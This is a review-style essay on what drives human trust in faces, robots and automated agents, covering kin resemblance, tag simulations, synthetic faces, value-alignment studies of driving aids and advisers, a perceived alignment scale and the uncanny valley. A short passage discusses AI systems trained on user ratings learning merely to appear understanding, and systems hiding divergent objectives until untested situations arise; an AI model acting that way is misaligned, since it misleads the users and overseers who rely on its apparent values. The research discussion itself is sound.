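Bonnefon, Hopfensitz and De Neys (2017), in *Trustworthiness perception at zero acquaintance*, complained that researchers emphasised evidence that facial judgements are prejudiced over evidence that they are accurate, when there was little of either. They were right to ask researchers to hold both claims to the same standards. There is now more evidence about accuracy, and it supports a small effect at most. Someone who relies on a face to decide whom to trust will be wrong nearly as often as someone who tosses a coin, but will probably feel more confident in the decision.

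To explain why faces might predict conduct even slightly, Slepian and Ames (2015) suggest in *Internalized Impressions* that people absorb how others judge their faces. Someone whom others have always trusted on sight comes to expect trust and may behave accordingly. If so, the link depends on how others have responded to a person's face over a lifetime, and a newly built robot would have no such history.

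### Faces that resemble one's own

Resemblance to oneself is a more specific cue than a trustworthy look, and evolutionary biology offers a reason to pay attention to it. Under a rule proposed by the biologist W. D. Hamilton in 1964, a gene for helping others can spread when

r × b > c

where r is how closely the helper is related to the recipient, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper. For full siblings r is one half, so helping a brother or sister pays, in this genetic sense, when the benefit is more than twice the cost. Relatives thus have a partial overlap of interests that strangers lack. Animals that could recognise their relatives could direct their help to them, and one way to do so is to compare others' features with their own.

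In 2002 the psychologist Lisa DeBruine tested whether people do this with faces. Students at McMaster University in Canada played a trust game with partners whose photographs she had blended on a computer, some with the player's own face and others with a stranger's. According to McMaster University's *Facing the truth*, players trusted the partners who resembled them more than two-thirds of the time, and the others half the time. Another 24 students, whose own features were in none of the pictures, saw the same blends and trusted both kinds equally, so the players' preference was not due to some blends looking nicer. Blends with celebrities such as Ben Affleck did not attract extra trust, so familiarity was not the explanation.

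DeBruine also looked at what players did when a partner had trusted them. Although resemblance made players more likely to trust a partner, they betrayed partners who resembled them just as often as partners who did not. Two strangers who look alike would therefore be more likely to trust each other, even though their risk of betrayal would be the same.

In a later experiment, DeBruine asked students which faces they found trustworthy and which they would prefer for a short or a long relationship. The University of Aberdeen's *Trustworthy not lustworthy* reports that students reacted most strongly against faces resembling their own when asked about a short-term relationship, such as a one-night stand. None of them had noticed the resemblance. A mechanism for recognising relatives would produce this combination of trust and sexual disinterest more easily than a general liking for familiar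 or attractive faces.

The effect of facial resemblance may be too weak to matter much outside the laboratory. *Does Facial Resemblance Enhance Cooperation?* (2012) objects that DeBruine's most reliable results come from a procedure built to detect even very small effects. The procedure blends a composite of 20 people with either the participant's face or somebody else's, then makes the participant choose between the resulting pictures. These pictures differ only in resemblance, whereas real strangers differ in many other ways. In the paper's own cooperation game, resemblance had no effect on how much people cooperated.

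Trust can also affect how much another person's face seems to resemble one's own. In Farmer, McKay and Tsakiris (2013), people played with partners who behaved in a trustworthy or untrustworthy way, and the trustworthy partners' faces came to look more like the players' own. Players also felt closer to these partners, rating the relationship at 3.34 on average, compared with 2.07 for the untrustworthy ones. A good friend's face may therefore seem familiar because of the friendship.

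### Growing up together

People have a better way of identifying their siblings, because they usually live with them. In 2007 Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides expected two facts about a shared childhood to predict how people treat a brother or sister. The first is whether someone has seen their own mother caring for the sibling as a newborn, which is excellent evidence that the two are related. A younger child cannot have seen this with an older sibling, so the second is the number of years they have lived together, which is a rougher guide.

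Both cues predicted altruism towards siblings, such as doing favours for them, and aversion to sex with them. The study involved more than 600 people, according to UCSB, the university where Tooby and Cosmides worked. Affection alone could explain the altruism, since people who have lived together for years have had more time to become fond of each other, but it explains the aversion less easily. Still, the study was observational, so other differences between families could account for part of the result.

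Stepfamilies help separate the effects of shared history from those of shared genes, because children in them may grow up with someone unrelated, or apart from a half-sibling. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* found that living together influenced sibling relationships more than genetic relatedness did. If the mechanism is meant to detect genetic relatives, treating a stepbrother as a brother is a mistake. But it may still be accurate as a guide to shared goals, because stepsiblings who share a home, parents and a household budget often want compatible things.

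A shared childhood is more informative than resemblance because it is much rarer among unrelated people. Many strangers look somewhat alike, but hardly any unrelated children live in the same house for fifteen years. A swindler also can't acquire a shared childhood at short notice, as he could a haircut or a smile. People who grow up together see whether the other shares, keeps promises, and behaves well when they think nobody is looking, which gives them evidence about each other's aims that they couldn't get from a photograph.

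A much shorter history helps too. Rezlescu and colleagues found that the advantage of a trustworthy-looking face fell from 42% to 6% when players also knew how their partner had behaved before. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) studied the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. They repeated an experiment in which people talked briefly before playing, and pooled their results with those of every other known repetition. People could predict each other's choices better than chance, even though they knew about the game beforehand and had a reason to deceive. A review, *Can We Detect Cooperators by Looking at Their Face?*, found small but significant accuracy after conversations and video clips, and lower accuracy from still pictures. Siuda, Schloesser and Fetchenhauer (2022) reached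 a similar conclusion in *Do We Know Whom to Trust?*.

Knowing someone seems to teach people more about their relationship with that person than about the person's character. In Siuda (2021), *Essays on Interpersonal Trust and Trustworthiness Detection*, people who had only just met could not tell who would repay their trust, while people who already knew each other could. The acquaintances seem to have judged by whether they had a good relationship with the person. They correctly judged whether somebody would be trustworthy towards them, but could not tell whether the same person would be trustworthy in general. A friend's recommendation is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, because the person recommended may be reliable only towards the friend, whom they like.

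### Tags and cheats

Looks could still support cooperation among strangers if everyone helped only those who looked like themselves. Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, tested this idea in a computer simulation. Each of 100 agents has a tag, which is a number between 0 and 1 that all the others can see, and a tolerance, which says how different another agent's tag may be. Agent A helps agent B when

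|tag of A − tag of B| ≤ tolerance of A

An agent A with a tag of 0.40 and a tolerance of 0.05 will help an agent whose tag is 0.43 and refuse one whose tag is 0.50. The help need not be mutual. If the agent at 0.43 has a tolerance of only 0.01, it will accept A's help but not help A in return.

In each generation, every agent meets three others chosen at random and decides whether to help each of them. When one agent helps another, the helper loses 0.1 points and the receiver gains 1. Every agent then compares its score with that of another random agent, and the higher scorer leaves an offspring, which inherits its tag and tolerance. One offspring in ten gets a completely new tag, and one in ten gets a slightly different tolerance. Agents remember nothing, so they cannot reward those who helped them or punish those who did not.

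Over 30 runs of 30,000 generations each, agents helped in about 74% of their meetings. Most of the population gathered around one tag and helped each other. Occasionally, agents with nearby tags and lower tolerances appeared, accepted help from the majority and gave little in return. Their higher scores let them take over, but their descendants had the same tag, so they began to help one another and a new cluster formed. When agents had only one or two meetings per generation, the rate of helping fell below 5%.

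Roberts and Sherratt (2002), in *Does similarity breed cooperation?*, found that the original simulation's result depended on a detail of its rule. Two agents with the same tag differ by zero, and no agent's tolerance could fall below zero, so every agent had to help those with exactly its own tag, however selfish it had otherwise become. When Roberts and Sherratt let agents refuse to help even these, cooperation collapsed. The original simulation had shown that agents who always help their own kind can flourish, but it had left out agents who could refuse to, and these were the most likely to undermine cooperation.

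The original rule would be correct for agents that cannot have the tag without also helping. Some real agents might be like this, for example if one gene produced both. Biologists call this a green-beard effect, after an imaginary gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them kind to others who have one. But this defence of the rule assumes a link between the tag and helping, and whether such a link exists for human faces is still in question.

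Suppose all 100 agents have the same tag, and 99 of them help everyone who has it. On average, a helper receives about 3 points per generation and loses 0.3 by helping, which leaves 2.7. The other agent is a cheat that has the tag but never helps anyone, so it keeps the full 3 points. If half the agents are cheats, a helper receives about 1.5 points and keeps 1.2, while a cheat keeps 1.5. Cheats always score 0.3 points more than helpers, but everyone's score falls as the number of cheats grows.

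If every agent scored exactly its average, cheats would win every comparison with a helper. A helper would fill a place in the next generation only if both agents compared were helpers, so the share of helpers would be squared each generation. Starting at 99%, it would fall to 98%, then 96%, reaching 28% after seven generations and less than 1% after nine. Luck would slow this decline in a real run, because some agents happen to meet more helpers than others. A mutation that gave a few helpers a new tag might also protect them until a cheat acquired it too. Throughout the decline, the original tag would be as easy to see as it was when nearly every agent with it was a helper.

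Jaeger and colleagues cite the same argument against human faces as a reliable sign of character. If some facial feature did reveal trustworthiness, selfish people who had it would benefit from being trusted without having to be trustworthy. Over many generations they would multiply until the feature was a poor guide to character. This could happen even with bone structure, which is harder to fake than a smile, because selfish people can inherit it. A correlation of about 0.14 is roughly what one might expect to remain.

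### Faces with nobody behind them

Computers can now generate faces of people who don't exist. One method, the generative adversarial network, trains two programs against each other. One produces images, and the other learns to distinguish them from photographs of real people. Each improves in response to the other, until the images are very hard to tell from photographs.

In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (Nightingale and Farid, 2022), 223 people rated the trustworthiness of artificial and real faces on a seven-point scale. The artificial faces scored 4.82 on average and the real ones 4.48. The difference is modest, but it counts against the idea that faces reveal intentions, since the artificial faces have no intentions behind them. In a separate test, 315 people tried to say which faces were real and got 48% right, slightly worse than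 guessing.

People probably trust these synthetic faces more because the programs produce faces close to the average of the photographs they learned from. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (2025) cites the suggestion that people mistake synthetic faces for real ones because they look more average and more familiar. If averageness also explains the extra trust, a method that produced more distinctive faces should reduce it. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* tested faces made by diffusion, a newer method that gradually turns random noise into an image. Participants found these faces slightly more distinctive than real ones, and they classified real faces as real much more often than they did synthetic ones. Nightingale and Farid's result may therefore not hold for every image generator, though this study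 did not measure trust.

Robbins and Grigoryeva (2024), in *The effects of facial appearance on measures of generalized trust*, showed human and AI-generated faces to 5,001 American adults to test whether the choice of faces affects how well questionnaires measure trust in strangers. It made almost no difference. People seem to answer questions about trusting artificial and real faces in much the same way, which makes artificial faces useful to both survey researchers and fraudsters. People have already used synthetic faces to make fake social media accounts more believable, then harassed others from those accounts. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, found that people could not reliably pick out artificial pictures even of faces they knew, so knowing the person shown is no longer much protection.

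Large eyes, a round face and thin eyebrows tend to make an adult look trustworthy, and courts have been more lenient towards baby-faced defendants. In *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness*, Barrow and Moore (2025) tested whether people also trust a robot more if it looks like a baby. They used Furhat, a robot head that projects a moving digital face onto a translucent mask from behind, so an experimenter can widen its eyes by changing a number in a program.

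Barrow and Moore made eight faces by varying eye size (large or small), eye shape (round or narrow) and eyebrow thickness (thin or thick). Thirty-two people at the University of Sheffield sat in front of the robot, rated each face for trustworthiness on a seven-point scale and decided how many tokens to send it in an investment game. They could not talk to the robot and never learned how many tokens it returned. Barrow and Moore offered them a chance to win a £25 voucher to encourage them to take the game seriously.

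Faces with round eyes averaged 4.3 on the scale, compared with 3.7 for faces with narrow eyes, and people sent significantly more tokens to the round-eyed faces. The other two features had no clear effect. Faces with thin eyebrows scored slightly higher, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Large eyes scored about the same as small ones overall, though some participants described them as "very intense" or "alien in appearance". The highest-rated face had small round eyes and thin eyebrows, so the results are better evidence that people trust round eyes than that they trust baby faces. Barrow and Moore caution that the result might differ in countries where people's eyes tend to have other shapes.

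Participants in Sheffield had even less information to judge by than the players in Zurich, whose partners were 31 different people. The Sheffield participants saw the same robot in every round, and between rounds the projector went dark for three seconds and came back on with different eyes.

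## A virtual driver that shares its user's face or goals

People could judge the Sheffield robot by its eyes, but they had no goals of its to learn about. Frank Verberne, Jaap Ham and Cees Midden, psychologists at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands, instead told people a machine's goals without showing them a face. They wanted to know what would persuade drivers to hand control to an automated car, and they drew on two older ideas. One is that people respond to computers much as they respond to other people. The other, from research on risk, is that people trust people and institutions whose values and goals resemble their own. If both are right, drivers should trust a car more when its goals match theirs.

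Verberne, Ham and Midden tested three of the ways a machine can resemble its user. It can have the same priorities, move in the same way or have a similar face. The driver can learn something about how the car will drive only from its priorities.

### Cruise control with the driver's priorities

Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. In the first Eindhoven study, 57 people ranked four driving goals (energy efficiency, speed, comfort and safety) by importance. Some then read descriptions of cruise-control systems with the same ranking as their own, while others read about systems with the reverse ranking. People trusted the systems more when the ranking matched theirs. Such a ranking is closer to a value than to a goal, because it stays the same from one journey to the next.

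Another possible explanation, besides shared goals, is that people may have distrusted the system with the reversed ranking simply because it sounded dangerous. Most people probably rank safety high, so reversing their ranking would put it near the bottom. Verberne, Ham and Midden recognised this problem and dropped safety from the list in their second study, *Trusting Automation Technology for Safer Roads*. In that study, 61 people ranked comfort, energy efficiency and speed, and read descriptions that gave the system's ranking alongside their own. The two rankings were either identical or reversed.

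On a seven-point scale, trust averaged 4.40 for systems with the participant's ranking and 3.95 for systems with the reverse ranking. The difference was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which tests for an effect only in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence on acceptability was stronger. On a scale from −2 to 2, systems with the same ranking scored 0.58 and systems with the reverse ranking scored −0.10. Removing safety from the four goals may have weakened both effects, because reversing a list of three leaves the middle one in place, while reversing a list of four moves every goal.

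The same study also varied what the systems did. People rated their trust at 4.78 for a system that only advised the driver when to brake or accelerate, 4.10 for one that took over the pedals and announced what it was doing, and 3.65 for one that took over without giving any information. The gap between the adviser and the silent system was two and a half times as large as the gap between shared and reversed goals. People seem to have cared more about keeping control and knowing what the system was doing than about whose priorities it followed.

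Participants never used a cruise control. The rankings were on the screen, so participants did not have to infer the systems' goals. The two studies therefore show how people respond once they believe a machine shares their goals, but not whether they can infer shared goals from the machine itself.

### Bob

In 2015 the same team gave the car a virtual driver named Bob, whom 111 people met in a driving simulator. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Similarity to Human Drivers Inspires Trust in Self-Driving Cars*, half of them met a Bob whose face, head movements and driving goals matched their own. His face was a digital blend, half the participant's and half a standard male face. The other participants met a Bob who had not been adjusted to resemble them.

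The experimenters measured trust in two settings. In an investment game, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many credits they gave Bob. In the simulator, participants planned routes with Bob's help and let him drive. The group with the similar Bob trusted him more, both before and after the single simulated journey, and worried less about their physical safety.

Both versions of Bob had a human face and a human name, so human-likeness cannot explain the difference between them. But the face, the head movements and the goals all changed together, and any one of them could have produced the whole effect. Verberne and his colleagues also found that the effect depended on how similar to themselves participants thought Bob was. This finding does not show which change was responsible, since participants could have felt similar to Bob because of his face or his goals.

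The experimenters could have separated the three by making each one similar or dissimilar independently of the others. That would have required eight versions of Bob, with about 14 participants each. The experiment would have lost little precision, since every participant would still have counted towards the comparison for each feature. The most useful version would have been a Bob with the participant's face and the opposite priorities. If people had trusted him more than a Bob with a stranger's face and their own priorities, the face would have led them to choose the worse driver for them.

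People trusted Bob more in the car but no more with money in the investment game. This might suggest that his goals won them over, because his views on comfort and speed have no bearing on whether he will return credits. A face that signalled good character ought to have helped in both settings.

### Head movements and faces

An earlier Eindhoven experiment makes this clue less useful. People often copy each other's posture without noticing, and such mimicry makes them like each other more. Verberne and colleagues had a virtual agent repeat each participant's head movements several seconds later. In a comparison group, the agent repeated the previous participant's head movements, so it moved just as naturally in both groups. For each of ten routes, participants then chose whether to plan it themselves, which was safe, or let the agent plan it, which was risky. Participants whom the agent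 had mimicked let it plan more routes.

In *Trusting digital chameleons* (Verberne, Ham and colleagues, 2013), participants played both this route game and an investment game. Mimicry increased liking and trust in the route game but not in the investment game. Bob's results had the same pattern, but the experimenters in the mimicry study had changed only the head movements, so we cannot conclude from the pattern that shared goals were responsible for people's trust in Bob. Similarity may matter more when people are judging whether an agent can plan a route than whether it will share money.

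Verberne and his colleagues also designed a study of the face alone, which they described before they had any results. They made a three-dimensional model of each participant's head and blended it equally with a standard one. Half the participants would play with an agent that had their own blended face, and the other half with an agent that had somebody else's. Every agent's face was a blend, so the quality of the blending could not explain a difference between the groups. They predicted that people would trust the agent that resembled them, as people trust photographs blended with their own face.

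A machine's face can also affect trust in other ways. Purdue Polytechnic's *Polytechnic researchers find ‘familiar’ AI-powered virtual agents trusted more* describes a virtual reality experiment with an agent modelled on a professor the participants knew. They trusted it more than an unfamiliar agent and thought it more knowledgeable, although both gave the same information. The agent also had the professor's voice, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of the face either.

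Shared goals and copied head movements can thus each increase trust without a similar face, and it is unclear how much, if anything, Bob's face added. The source of the trust matters because shared priorities are a reason to trust a driver if the car really follows them, but a copied head movement is not, since software can replay it whatever the car is going to do.

The Eindhoven team saw similarity as a way to persuade people to let the car drive. They argued that automated cars could prevent accidents caused by human error, but only if people were willing to use them. If a car drives better than its owner, giving it a face like the owner's may bring the owner's trust closer to the level its driving justifies, but the face would raise trust just as much if the car drove worse.

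### A car called Iris

Human features can also make people trust a car more, even when those features aren't modeled on the user. In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car. A second had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter explained its features. A third had the same automated car, but it was called Iris, referred to as female, and had a recorded human voice that gave nearly the same explanations as the experimenter.

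After about six minutes of driving, participants rated how well the car could sense, anticipate and plan. On a scale from 0 to 10, the ordinary car averaged 2.6, the nameless automated car 5.9 and Iris 7.3. People with Iris reported trusting the car slightly more than those with the nameless version, but the difference was not significant.

On a second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit the participant's car in a simulated crash that was almost impossible to avoid. Waytz and his colleagues measured how much each person's heart rate rose, and 42 students watched videos of the drives and rated how startled each person looked. On a measure combining heart rate and these ratings, people with Iris stayed calmer than people with the nameless car. They also blamed the car and its makers less.

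Waytz and colleagues call this calmness behavioural trust, but it differs from handing over a route or money, because nobody chose to stay calm. The two parts of the measure were also only weakly correlated (0.28). A friendly recorded voice might relax people without making them more willing to depend on the car. The lower blame is also ambiguous, since the other driver was plainly at fault. If the car had caused the crash, people might have judged Iris more harshly than a nameless car. General Motors paid for part of the research.

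Trusting a machine's ability is different from trusting that it shares one's goals. Waytz and his colleagues predicted that a machine that seems to have a mind will seem better at its job, whatever the job is. For example, they expected a military robot to seem more lethal if it appeared able to think and plan. Giving a machine a name and a voice may therefore increase confidence in its ability without making anyone believe that it is on their side. This distinction is easy to overlook with a car, because the car and its passenger usually have the same goal of reaching the destination safely.

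### Values expressed in advice

The cruise-control studies stated the system's priorities outright. Priorities are harder to recognise when people have to infer them from what a machine says. In *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021) gave 89 people a standard questionnaire that ranks ten values, including security, benevolence and achievement. They then set up five software agents for each person. One promoted the person's two highest-ranked values, the next promoted the third and fourth, and so on down to the two lowest.

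Participants imagined they were about to enter a building to rescue a hostage, and each agent advised them by text. All five agents reported traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear. The rest of each agent's advice reflected its values. For example, an agent that promoted security and self-direction told participants to follow protocol and hand the kidnapper to the police, but let them choose their own equipment.

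Contrary to the design, participants rated the agent with their third and fourth values as more similar to themselves than the agent with their top two. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore compared trust with perceived similarity instead of the five intended levels. Perceived similarity and trust were moderately correlated (0.46), and more than 72% of participants chose to take along the agent they had ranked highest on both.

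This is weaker evidence than the title suggests. The same people rated similarity and trust one after the other, so someone who liked an agent's tone might have scored it highly on both. Trust may also create a sense of similarity, as it did when players came to see more of their own face in partners who had treated them well. The failure of the original plan is still informative, because it showed that a few sentences written to express particular values did not reliably lead people to recognise those values as their own.

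### Advice that adapts to the user

People can learn more about a machine's priorities from a series of decisions. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) studied a simulated military search in which a software agent advises a person at one building after another. The person can send in an armoured robot first, which is safe but slow, or go straight in, which is fast but dangerous if there is a threat inside. The right choice depends on how the person weighs health against time.

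In the researchers' computer model, going in unprotected when there is a threat costs 10 units of health, and using the armoured robot costs 10 units of time. If *w* is the weight on health, 1 − *w* is the weight on time and *p* is the probability of a threat, the expected costs of a single search are

going straight in: 10 × *w* × *p*

using the armoured robot: 10 × (1 − *w*)

A person who puts a weight of 0.7 on health and an adviser that puts 0.5 on it may agree or disagree, depending on the probability of a threat. If the probability is 30%, the person's expected loss is 2.1 for going straight in and 3 for using the armoured robot. With the adviser's weights, the losses are 1.5 and 5, so going straight in is the better choice in both cases. If the probability is 70%, the person's expected loss for going straight in rises to 4.9, so the person now prefers the robot. The adviser still recommends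 going straight in, because its losses are 3.5 and 5.

This helps explain the main result of the simulations, in which conflicting priorities reduced trust when threats were common but had little effect when they were rare. It also means that a run of good advice in easy conditions reveals little about an adviser's priorities. In a simulation of the opposite case, trust was generally low even though an extremely cautious person had an equally cautious adviser. The adviser recommended precautions against threats that might occur, but the person judged the advice by its outcome and trusted the adviser less whenever a precaution proved unnecessary.

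Bhat and colleagues then tested 24 students, who each completed three missions of 40 buildings with 23 threats. In one mission, the adviser followed its own fixed priorities. In another, it estimated the student's priorities from their choices and used them to predict what the student would do, but still based its recommendations on its own priorities. In the remaining mission, it estimated the student's priorities and adopted them. Students did not know which version they had.

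Students' average trust was 42 out of 100 for the fixed adviser and 65 for the one that adopted their priorities. It was 45 for the adviser that estimated their priorities without adopting them, so estimating alone did little for trust. Students overrode the fixed adviser about 12 times per mission and the one that adopted their priorities about four times.

Students were also less frustrated when the adviser adopted their priorities, but their results did not improve significantly. They usually had enough information to decide for themselves, so they ignored advice that did not suit them. None of these effects depended on a face. The students trusted the adviser more because its recommendations suited them better, which is a sounder reason than resemblance.

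### Measuring perceived alignment

Mehrotra's agents show why researchers need to check what users believe about a system's values as well as what its designers intended. Hegemann and colleagues built the Perceived Value Alignment Scale to measure these beliefs. They collected 1,429 statements from existing questionnaires and reduced them to 106 with help from seven experts. They showed 607 people scenarios involving machines such as an automated car, a household robot and a travel chatbot, and asked how much they agreed with each statement. The answers fell into two groups, which the researchers confirmed with a further sample of 259 people. The final scale has 13 statements.

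Eight of the 13 items measure value understanding, or how far the system seems to grasp what matters to the user and why. Users rate, for example, whether it "can put itself in my shoes" or "knows why I prefer a certain action". The other five measure value manifestation, or how far the system's actions and their results reflect what the user wanted. These five all describe failures, such as "led me away from what I wanted", so disagreeing with them raises the score.

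The overall score is the average of two parts, understanding and manifestation, each rated from 1 to 5. A system rated 5 for understanding and 1 for manifestation gets the same overall score as one rated 3 for both, although the first seems to understand exactly what its user wants but does something else. Hegemann and her colleagues therefore recommend reporting both parts.

To test the scale, the researchers showed people one of two videos of an automated car turning left across traffic. In one the car took a risk, and in the other it waited for oncoming vehicles to stop. The careful car scored much higher on manifestation (a difference of 0.81 standard deviations) and only slightly higher on understanding (0.24). The researchers also compared two travel chatbots. One planned a budget trip to London, England, while the other chose London, Ontario, and ignored the budget. The difference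 in manifestation was larger, at 0.96.

Confusing two cities looks more like incompetence than a conflict of values. The scale records that the user did not get what they wanted, but not whether the system lacked the ability or was pursuing something else. Another problem is that giving Bob the user's face might raise his score on one of the statements about understanding, that the system "and I have similar identities", even if his driving priorities stayed the same.

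Both parts of the scale correlate with trust, at 0.64 for manifestation and 0.60 for understanding. Manifestation was most closely related to judgements of reliability and competence. Perceived alignment and trust thus tend to go together, but they are distinct. People can trust a system because it has done well at the tasks they have seen, yet it may still pursue outcomes they would reject in a situation nobody tested. The mail assistant that refused the student's extension could have earned its teacher's trust through months of routine replies.

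A high score on the scale does not rule this out either, because users see what a system does but have to guess its objectives. Two systems with different objectives can behave identically for a long time, like the adviser and the searcher, who agreed as long as threats were rare. They will receive the same scores until their objectives require different actions.

Hegemann and her colleagues suggest that developers could use the scale to train AI systems, either by rewarding a system when users give it high scores or by having another model answer on the users' behalf. They warn that a system trained this way may learn only to appear understanding. They therefore recommend combining the scores with measures of behaviour that do not depend on the user's impression. For the mail assistant, one such measure could be how many of its replies the teacher has to correct.

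## Near-human robot faces

The Eindhoven team blended each participant's face into Bob's because they expected people to trust a driver who resembled them. But a closer copy can reduce trust. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025), a review of research on uncanniness and trust, describes a study in which Weisman and Peña showed each participant a talking head with their own face. The copy made people uneasy, and their unease reduced their trust in messages written by AI. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori had predicted in 1970 that a near-copy of a human would disturb people.

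### Mori's graph

Mori drew his prediction as a graph, based on personal experience and conjecture. The horizontal axis is human-likeness and runs from an industrial robot to a real person. The vertical axis is *shinwakan*, an unusual Japanese word that translators have rendered as affinity, familiarity, warmth and likability. The curve rises as machines become more like people, plunges when the likeness is close but imperfect, and rises again to its highest point at a real person. Mori called the plunge *bukimi no tani*. According to *An Uncanny Mind*, Kageki's (2012) interview with Mori, the English name "uncanny valley" first appeared in a 1978 book by Jasia Reichardt.

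One of Mori's examples is an artificial hand so detailed that people take it for a real one. In IEEE Spectrum's translation of his essay, *The Uncanny Valley*, he imagines somebody shaking it and noticing its cold, limp grip. The sense of affinity disappears at that moment, although the hand's owner is as friendly as before. Mori put corpses in the valley and zombies at the bottom of it. He also thought that movement would make the curve steeper. Popular Science's *Original Paper Discussing “Uncanny Valley” Now Available in English* (2012) quotes his story of a craftsman who wakes at night, goes down to his workshop and finds the mannequins moving.

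Both axes have caused problems. Because *shinwakan* has no exact English equivalent, some experimenters ask how familiar a robot looks and others how likeable or eerie. The answers can differ, since wasps, for example, are familiar but few people like them. Corpses and zombies are awkward examples of nearly human things because they are also dead, and death may disturb people for other reasons. To avoid such confusions, some of the methodologists Alipour and colleagues cite want experimenters to use at least five degrees of human-likeness and have people rate human-likeness and eeriness separately.

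Neither axis measures trust. Someone could find the artificial hand repulsive and still let its owner carry a suitcase.

### Eighty robots and an investment game

Maya Mathur and David Reichling published one of the best-known tests of Mori's idea in 2016. Many earlier experimenters had blended pictures of humans and robots, which can distort a face in ways unrelated to how human it looks. Slate (2015) explains that Mathur and Reichling instead used photographs of 80 real social robots. In separate experiments, participants rated how human each face looked and how likeable it was, and the likeability ratings followed Mori's curve.

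Mathur and Reichling then had people play an investment game with the same faces. Players could send each robot up to $100 of imaginary money. The instructions said that the robot would decide how much to return and that good players would earn a real bonus. Players sent less to robots in the valley, but this dip was shallower than the dip in liking, according to Atlas of Science's *New study of robot faces helps resolve debate over “Uncanny Valley”*. In the summary reproduced in MindBlog's *Trusting robots, but not androids* (2015), Mathur and Reichling write that the valley "may subtly alter" how people trust robots and that it "penetrated even more deeply" to influence decisions about trust. The second phrase probably means that the valley affected what people did as well as what they said, since the dip in money sent was smaller. They found a similar pattern with six digitally composed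 faces that differed only in how mechanical or human they looked. A robot's expression also affected how much players sent, but Alipour and colleagues report that the valley did not depend on expression.

The dip in money may have been shallower because disliking a partner is different from expecting the partner to cheat. A player who finds a robot creepy may still think that its software will return some of the money. Mathur and Reichling inferred from the players' choices that the players had considered the robots' intentions, but iCog objects that they may have trusted the robots only as one trusts a ladder. If so, players who sent less to a strange-looking robot may have thought it was badly made rather than dishonest.

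Oudah, Makovi and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, ran a similar game with computer-generated faces. They first made five series of images ranging from machine to human and had 1,000 people rate them. Not every series produced Mori's curve, and they chose one with a deep valley for the game, so their experiment shows what happens to trust when there is a valley but not how common valleys are.

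The 730 players generally sent more money the more human the robot looked, but the amount dropped for the robot with the uncanny face. On average, they sent more than half their money to every robot except that one. The drop was smaller in another game, in which players gave money away and could get nothing back. An uncanny face therefore seems to reduce trust as well as generosity.

Both experiments measured how much people trusted the robots, not whether robots with uncanny faces deserved less trust. There is little reason to think these robots deserved less, since a robot's face need not be related to the software that decides how much to return.

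Mathur, Reichling and colleagues (2020), in *Uncanny but not confusing*, later used 122 robot faces and 60 human ones to locate the uncanny valley precisely. They asked 358 people in four countries to imagine asking each face a question at a museum's information booth, and to rate how pleasant or creepy this might be. Human-likeness was scored from −100 (extremely mechanical) to 100 (extremely human). Liking, also scored from −100 to 100, reached a first peak of −18 at a human-likeness of −81, fell to −67 at a human-likeness of −24, and rose to 60 at a human-likeness of 93.

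The results differ from Mori's graph in two ways. People mildly disliked even the robots at the first peak, so a designer who chooses an obviously mechanical face cannot count on people liking it. The least popular faces were also more mechanical than human, whereas Mori put the valley close to the human end.

### Studies that find no valley

Other researchers have found curves of a different shape. In an online experiment reported in *Social, but still uncanny* (Kühne, Bendel and colleagues, 2025), liking and trust fell steadily as robots looked more human, and creepiness rose. Participants who had first read a text about robots as companions liked and trusted the robots more overall, but the decline was the same. This decline could be the descent into Mori's valley, if none of the robots looked human enough to reach the other side. It still contradicts the first part of his curve, where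 liking should rise.

*Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* (Mara, Appel and Gnambs, 2022) pooled 131 evaluations of robots from 49 studies with 3,556 participants. Liking rose with human-likeness and levelled off about three-quarters of the way up the scale. The studies could not show whether liking falls beyond that point, because hardly any of the robots looked more human than that. Human-likeness explained only about 5% of the variation in liking between samples. People rated moving robots as more human-like than static ones, but movement did not change the curve in the way Mori had predicted, though this result is tentative because only 19 of the evaluations were of static robots.

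The shortage of very human-like robots cannot be the whole explanation, because the least popular faces in Mathur's later study were only about 38% of the way from mechanical to human, well within the range that Mara and colleagues covered. The results may differ because of how people saw the robots. Mathur's participants rated 182 faces and could compare them, while the typical sample in Mara's analysis rated a single robot, often the well-liked Nao. People may find a face odd when they see it among many others, but not be bothered by it when they see the whole robot on its own.

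The evidence on trust is just as mixed. Alipour and colleagues found 53 studies of uncanniness and trust, and in 41 of them researchers tested whether the two were related. Seventeen reported a direct effect on trust, 24 reported an effect that depended on or worked through another factor, and 10 reported none. These add up to more than 41 because ten studies reported both kinds of effect. In another seven studies, researchers failed to produce an uncanny valley. Alipour and colleagues accepted each team's interpretation of its own results, so their count may overstate the evidence for an effect.

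In a study by Jung and colleagues, 505 people saw five increasingly human-like robots, presented as either hotel receptionists or tutors. Trust dipped in both cases, but less for the tutors. Tu and colleagues showed robot faces to 255 adults and found a dip in trust among those under 60. Among participants aged 60 to 87, trust rose with human likeness, without a dip. In a study of 119 people by Kim, hyper-realistic avatars seemed more uncanny than cartoonish ones, but people trusted both equally. An avatar can therefore cause more unease without being trusted less.

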